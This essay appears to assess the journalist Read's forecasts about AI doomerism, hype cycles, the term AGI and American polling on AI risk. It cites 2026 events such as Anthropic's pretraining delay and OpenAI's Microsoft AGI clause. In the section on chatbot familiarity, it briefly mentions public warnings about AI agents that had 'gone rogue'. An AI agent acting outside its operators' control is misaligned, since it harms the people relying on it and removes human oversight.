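Read thinks executives give up on doomerism once it threatens returns. A good test is whether any company has slowed down when it didn't have to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches human values and intentions. He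 said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. He argued that a six-week delay is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI will advance. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

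In another commitment that may matter more, Amodei said that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the delay Amodei described in September, when he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

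These figures help Read less than they seem to, because they measure how much the delay improves safety, while his argument depends on how much money it costs. Six weeks without a training run could be expensive for Anthropic and still do very little for anyone else. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer, which is a real sacrifice if it lasts. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. ABC News gave no reason for the rise, so it would be rash to credit the delay, but doomerism hardly kept investors from their payout in this case.

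A group of chatbot subscribers has made a more hostile version of Read's point about incumbents. According to the Associated Press, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. The logic is that rivals who all slow down together can spend less without falling behind, while their customers wait longer for better products. The allegation is so far unproven. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the slowdown is just talk, because if the companies have barely slowed down, their customers have lost very little.

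Some of the harshest critics of Amodei's essay believe in the risk more strongly than he does. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential, and that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to show others how to do it responsibly. Read had noticed something similar at OpenAI, which feared AGI and was hurrying to build it.

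### Three forecasts

In his 2023 essay, Read made three predictions that we can now check. He expected executives like Altman to speak less about extinction, though not to stop entirely. He thought companies would release models more often. He also suspected that ordinary people would become less afraid as they used chatbots.

In 2023, Read doubted that Altman would still sign the open letter on existential risk that he had signed earlier that year. For about two years, Read seemed right. In May 2023, Altman had asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. But in January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called it a must-read. Amodei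 called for an industry slowdown in September, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants to pace development too.

Read predicted the end of "business-class" doomerism, but three years later the head of a newly listed company was telling the world to slow down. In Read's defense, Amodei was never one of Altman's allies. He also rejects the word "doomerism", which he uses for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, so the label has become unfashionable even among executives who give the warnings.

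Read was right that releases would speed up. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised forecasts after three months and had new leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to include. Version numbers exaggerate the pace a little, since the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is smaller than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Read's explanation has held up less well. He expected releases to speed up as executives put less effort into warning about extinction, but Anthropic kept releasing models while its chief executive warned louder than anyone. Competition seems enough to explain the pace.

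### Does using a chatbot make people less afraid?

In his third forecast, Read expected doomerism to fade from public view. He wrote that it is "much harder to be scared of apocalyptic A.I." after playing around with ChatGPT, so he welcomed frequent releases, which he expected to demystify the technology. He thought the models would do harm, but in "familiar and prosaic" ways.

YouGov (2023) surveyed Americans on the Monday of the OpenAI crisis and found that 43 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. A year later the figure was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site, so at first Read seemed to be right. But concern was rising again by 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely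 changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

Americans also expressed concern about AI in other polls. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That number isn't comparable with YouGov's 43 percent, because it is easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. It is safer to compare answers to the same question over time. Roser (2026) did this with a Pew Research Center question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data. In 2021 about two Americans were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Roser also compared five surveys with different wording, and in each, more people were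 negative about AI than positive.

Meanwhile, people started using the products. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). In Quinnipiac's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent in about a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The pattern also appears between countries. In a Gallup study described in Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future.

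None of this proves that using a chatbot frightens people. Use and fear could have risen for separate reasons, and someone who finds ChatGPT harmless may still be alarmed by the news. People might be even more afraid if they had never tried it. A proper test would follow the same people before and after they began using AI. The closest evidence in these polls is from YouGov, which found in late 2024 that 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36 percent of everyone. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, but if familiarity were reassuring, we would expect the first group to be less worried.

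A more likely problem with Read's idea is that familiarity reassures people only about what they know. People who played with ChatGPT in 2023 learned that it made silly mistakes and did nothing until asked. That taught them little about an AI agent that works for hours on its own. Quinnipiac's September survey followed a series of public warnings about agents that had gone rogue, and people's experience with ChatGPT in 2023 gave them no grounds to dismiss those warnings.

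Read was more accurate about how much people care. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Most of the worried voters either don't quite mean it or don't think voting will help. Support for slowing down is still broad. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that delayed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the people who run those companies. If executives were using extinction as an advertisement, it has worked much better on investors and recruits than on the public.

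## What Read says about AGI and the hype cycle

Read's forecast about fear is part of a wider account of how the public mood about AI changes. He sees the years since ChatGPT's release in 2022 as one long hype cycle containing shorter rises and falls, which he calls "epicycles".

### The swings

The first rise in hype lasted through most of 2023, when the loudest people online promised almost immediate upheaval. One post that Read quotes said AI would "nuke the bottom third of performers" in computer jobs within 24 months. The upheaval didn't arrive on schedule, many early products were worse than useless, and a backlash followed, especially against people who used AI in creative work. In *The A.I. backlash backlash*, published in March 2025, Read described a further turn. Prominent columnists were scolding the skeptics, and people otherwise critical of the tech industry had begun to defend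 using AI.

At the time he would not call this a new hype cycle. A year later he did, and he put its low point in late summer 2025, after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5. That September, on the *Read Max* podcast, he and the writer John Ganz discussed whether an "A.I. Bubble" might be bursting. Read wrote in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that by February 2026 the mood was at or near another peak. The main cause was Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

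Read bases this account on his own impressions of social media. He is an experienced observer, but he has no measure of hype, such as a count of articles or searches. The swings also vary widely in length. The first backlash lasted more than a year, while the fall in 2025 took about five months. It is easier to find a cycle in such a record afterward than to use it to predict the next turn.

Read's opinion of the products rose over the same period. In 2025 he accepted that models had become much more reliable since 2022, that many now gave sources a user could check, and that asking one a factual question was no longer necessarily worse than searching Google. He rarely used AI for writing or research, but found it "extremely useful" for transcribing audio and finding a word on the tip of his tongue. In 2026 he had Claude build a widget that collects the material for his weekly roundup and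 assembles the post. It saves him only about ten minutes a week, but he can't really program, and he suddenly had a whole list of other small tools he could make. He called the Claude agents the first widely noticed products of their kind whose most obvious use was not producing slop.

### The case against "AGI"

Despite this openness, Read wants journalists to stop using the term "artificial general intelligence". He was already suspicious of it in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues called a paper on GPT-4 *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Read wrote in his reading list that they could have reported the same results without the term, which had certainly won them a larger audience.

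Read's main complaint is that nobody has an agreed test for AGI. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, defined it as a system that can do "almost any cognitive task a human can do", which doesn't specify how many tasks or which human. Read also says there could never be a test, because intelligence is a "socio-cultural concept" whose meaning keeps shifting. This stronger claim is doubtful, and he doesn't need it. No natural line separates a slowdown from a recession, yet economists date recessions well enough. People could set a similar threshold for AGI if they accepted that it would be partly arbitrary.

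Read is more persuasive about what happens without an agreed threshold for AGI. People use "AGI" for the birth of a superintelligence, for software that can do office jobs, and for any impressive new model. Read adds, not entirely as a joke, that it may just mean AI companies will stop losing money. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is coming soon and expect completely different things. Musser still saw this confusion in September 2026, writing in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning had slipped since only technical papers used the term.

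Read also dislikes the way the term turns a continuing process into a deadline. He told CJR that people picture Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, when AI is already changing business, culture and politics and reporters could be covering that. This is a good reason not to wait for an announcement, but a gradual process can still have important thresholds, whatever people call them. For example, progress might speed up sharply if AI systems became able to improve themselves without human help.

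Finally, he argues that talk of AGI helps AI companies raise money, so a journalist who repeats it becomes "part of the industry". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, similarly calls today's chatbots brilliant marketing, saying the companies use them as proof that much bigger advances are close.

### AGI as $100 billion

Read's best example of this money interest was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's license lasted only until AGI, so the two companies had to say what AGI was. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording over the years:

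- **2018:** OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- **2023:** A new agreement, which the news site The Information described a year later, set a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- **October 2025:** The companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
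- **April 2026:** They agreed on payments that no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

Read called the $100 billion test one of the only verifiable definitions of AGI, but it was harder to verify than that suggests. The systems needed only the "capability" to earn the money, and OpenAI's board would decide, at its "reasonable discretion", whether they had it. Profit is also a poor measure of a machine's abilities because it depends on competition. A model that might earn $100 billion for a company with no rivals might earn far less if four other companies had equally good models.

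Observers saw OpenAI's power to make the decision as leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). Read concluded that journalists who treated AGI as real were doing Sam Altman a big favor. He overstated this, because a newspaper column could not trigger the clause. At most, public belief in AGI would have made a declaration look more reasonable, and OpenAI, which was losing money, would still have had to explain where $100 billion in profit would come from.

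Later agreements removed most of this incentive, then all of it. Microsoft (2025) said that under the October 2025 terms, its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI. A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same.

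So this part of Read's argument is out of date, but OpenAI still uses the term. In September 2026, before the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That is close to what Read had been saying, and it suggests that the contract was never OpenAI's main reason for using the term. Read's remark in February that people were talking about AGI less is also out of date.

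### Newton, Klein and Roose

Read wrote his 2025 essay in reply to several well-known journalists, who had a better case than a complaint about one word can answer.

In December 2024, the technology columnist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to uses of AI other than cheating on homework. A bank had halved its customers' losses to scams, and a patient who had lost his voice to ALS had got it back. Newton accused skeptics of "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while researchers raised the ceiling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic, had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly.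 Marcus replied that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, and that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't". Newton worried that people who expect AI to disappear will not prepare for the harm it could do if it succeeds.

Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* cited person after person, in government as well as at the AI companies, who had told him they expected AGI within two or three years. He also cited his own use of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. In minutes it had produced a report that he found at least as good as the median work of the teams he had worked with. In his reply, *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but did not think it was imminent.

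Klein's colleague Kevin Roose made the most complete argument, in a column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He found it striking that the people building AI were so alarmed, because nobody at Twitter or Pinterest in 2010 had warned him that their apps might cause chaos. He knew that executives profit from hype, so he pointed to independent experts who were saying similar things. He also cited a set of very hard competition math problems on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9 percent and its o1 model, released several months later, scored 74 percent. He argued that preparing was sensible even if AGI took until 2036, because most of the preparation, such as better cybersecurity and a modern power grid, was worth doing anyway.

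Read answered that insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years", and that even the smartest of them no longer had much credibility on timing. He thought Deep Research's format made its work look better than it was. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had warned that people were impressed by the look of a ten-page report and forgot how hard it is to check one. Read also noted that Klein's example was about replacing people who work for Klein, not Klein himself. He wondered who the "fake and sucks" crowd were, since Newton had admitted that even Marcus didn't quite say that. For serious criticism he recommended Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), a survey of the skeptics written in answer to Newton.

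Read's reply about timing has some force against Klein, who relied heavily on what insiders told him. But Read did not list the failed predictions, so we can't tell how bad the record was. A bad record is also no reason to expect AGI late, because it could come much later than insiders say or somewhat sooner. Roose's advice to prepare allows for both. Read's reply also doesn't address the test scores. Roose wrote that nobody who used AI regularly for serious work could think it had hit a plateau. In the same month, Read wrote that there was growing evidence of slowing progress. Roose was right about this, and by the following February Read thought that AI had advanced "by basically any metric".

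### Whether a vague word makes an empty forecast

The term AGI has no precise meaning, but Klein's sources would have been wrong under any definition if AI in 2028 were no more capable than it was in March 2025. The vagueness matters when the result is close, as it is now, because people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it can do "almost any" cognitive task.

Roose expected that. He predicted that at least one company would claim to have AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would then argue about whether it was "real" AGI. He also predicted that the argument mostly wouldn't matter, because very powerful systems would exist anyway. Brockman came close to making the claim in September 2026, and the argument began within days, as in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Roose's prediction was easy to get right, since a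 company can make such a claim whenever it likes. Read was arguably right too, since he had told CJR that there would be no moment when everyone woke up and agreed that AGI had arrived, and there wasn't one.

Forecasters can make predictions about AGI precise, though it takes some work. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one person defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He estimated separately how long employers would then take to hand over the work. Someone who wanted to bet against him first asked for a clear definition of "knowledge work", and wanted jobs created by 2030 to count too. Read complains that talk of AGI ignores how slowly institutions change, but the separate estimates show that a forecaster can include the delay and still expect AGI soon. Read therefore has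 a good case for asking people to define AGI, but not for ignoring their forecasts.

### The pandemic comparison

A new comparison, between AI and Covid, prompted Read's February 2026 essay. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, had made it in *Something Big Is Happening*, published on X, which had 75 million views by the site's own count. Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and most were not paying attention. He thought AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid", and that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term.

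Read said he had neither the interest nor the ability to answer this in substance. He advised readers not to change their careers or finances because of a post on X, and said the essay contained almost nothing new. He was interested in its choice of a pandemic as the metaphor. Everyone has lived through a pandemic, and the world after it was worse but still recognizable. He took the popularity of the comparison as a sign that "the range of credible futures is narrowing" from both ends. Fewer people were predicting a singularity, the point at which AI runs away from human understanding, and fewer were dismissing AI as a scam. Opinion was settling on AI as "transformative but not apocalyptic".

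This is a strange lesson to take from Shumer, who used the pandemic to argue that people were underestimating what was coming. In February 2020, people who extrapolated the curve of infections were right to doubt that ordinary life would continue. Read doesn't discuss that side of the comparison. He was also describing a change in opinion, and people can come to agree on something false. The agreement didn't last long, since warnings of extinction grew louder again later in the year.

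Read thinks there are better comparisons than the pandemic. In 2025 he told CJR that he liked to think of language models as something like the printing press, a new way to store human knowledge that people can also query. He took the idea from an article by Henry Farrell and colleagues. It suits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that builds things. In 2026 he proposed the internet and deindustrialization, two changes that took decades and whose clearest effects were social and political. He says someone who watched only the main economic statistics might have missed where those changes were happening.

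### The forecast of a low

In February, Read also predicted that the excitement about agents would bottom out in late 2026 or early 2027, as people got used to these programs and found their limits through long use.

Several economic figures support Read's view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune relayed in December. But two months is a short time, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. The productivity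 figures also offer Read only limited support, because if economic statistics can miss a transformation like deindustrialization, small measured gains don't show that AI's effects are small.

The mathematical results of the same autumn are strong evidence against his view. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. In November, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in their field. These results are compatible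 with Furman's figures, since a proof does not make an office more productive, but they are much harder to reconcile with a story in which 2026 is the year people discover what AI cannot do.

In early December the mood did not look like a low, and Anthropic's shares had just risen sharply. Read's forecast still has a few months to run, but he never said what would count as the bottom. A fall in share prices would not settle it, because investors can sell when they believe the alarming claims about AI as well as when they stop believing the hopeful ones. Two weeks after his essay, a report by a firm called Citrini caused stocks to fall sharply, and Read (2026), in *What I'm reading about A.I. economic doom and Trump's War on Iran*, classed the episode as "economic doom". Without an agreed test, a low in the hype cycle is about as hard to recognize as AGI. In late November the newest post on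 Read's Substack page was still the May notice of his move to Patreon, and his view of the autumn's results was not available.
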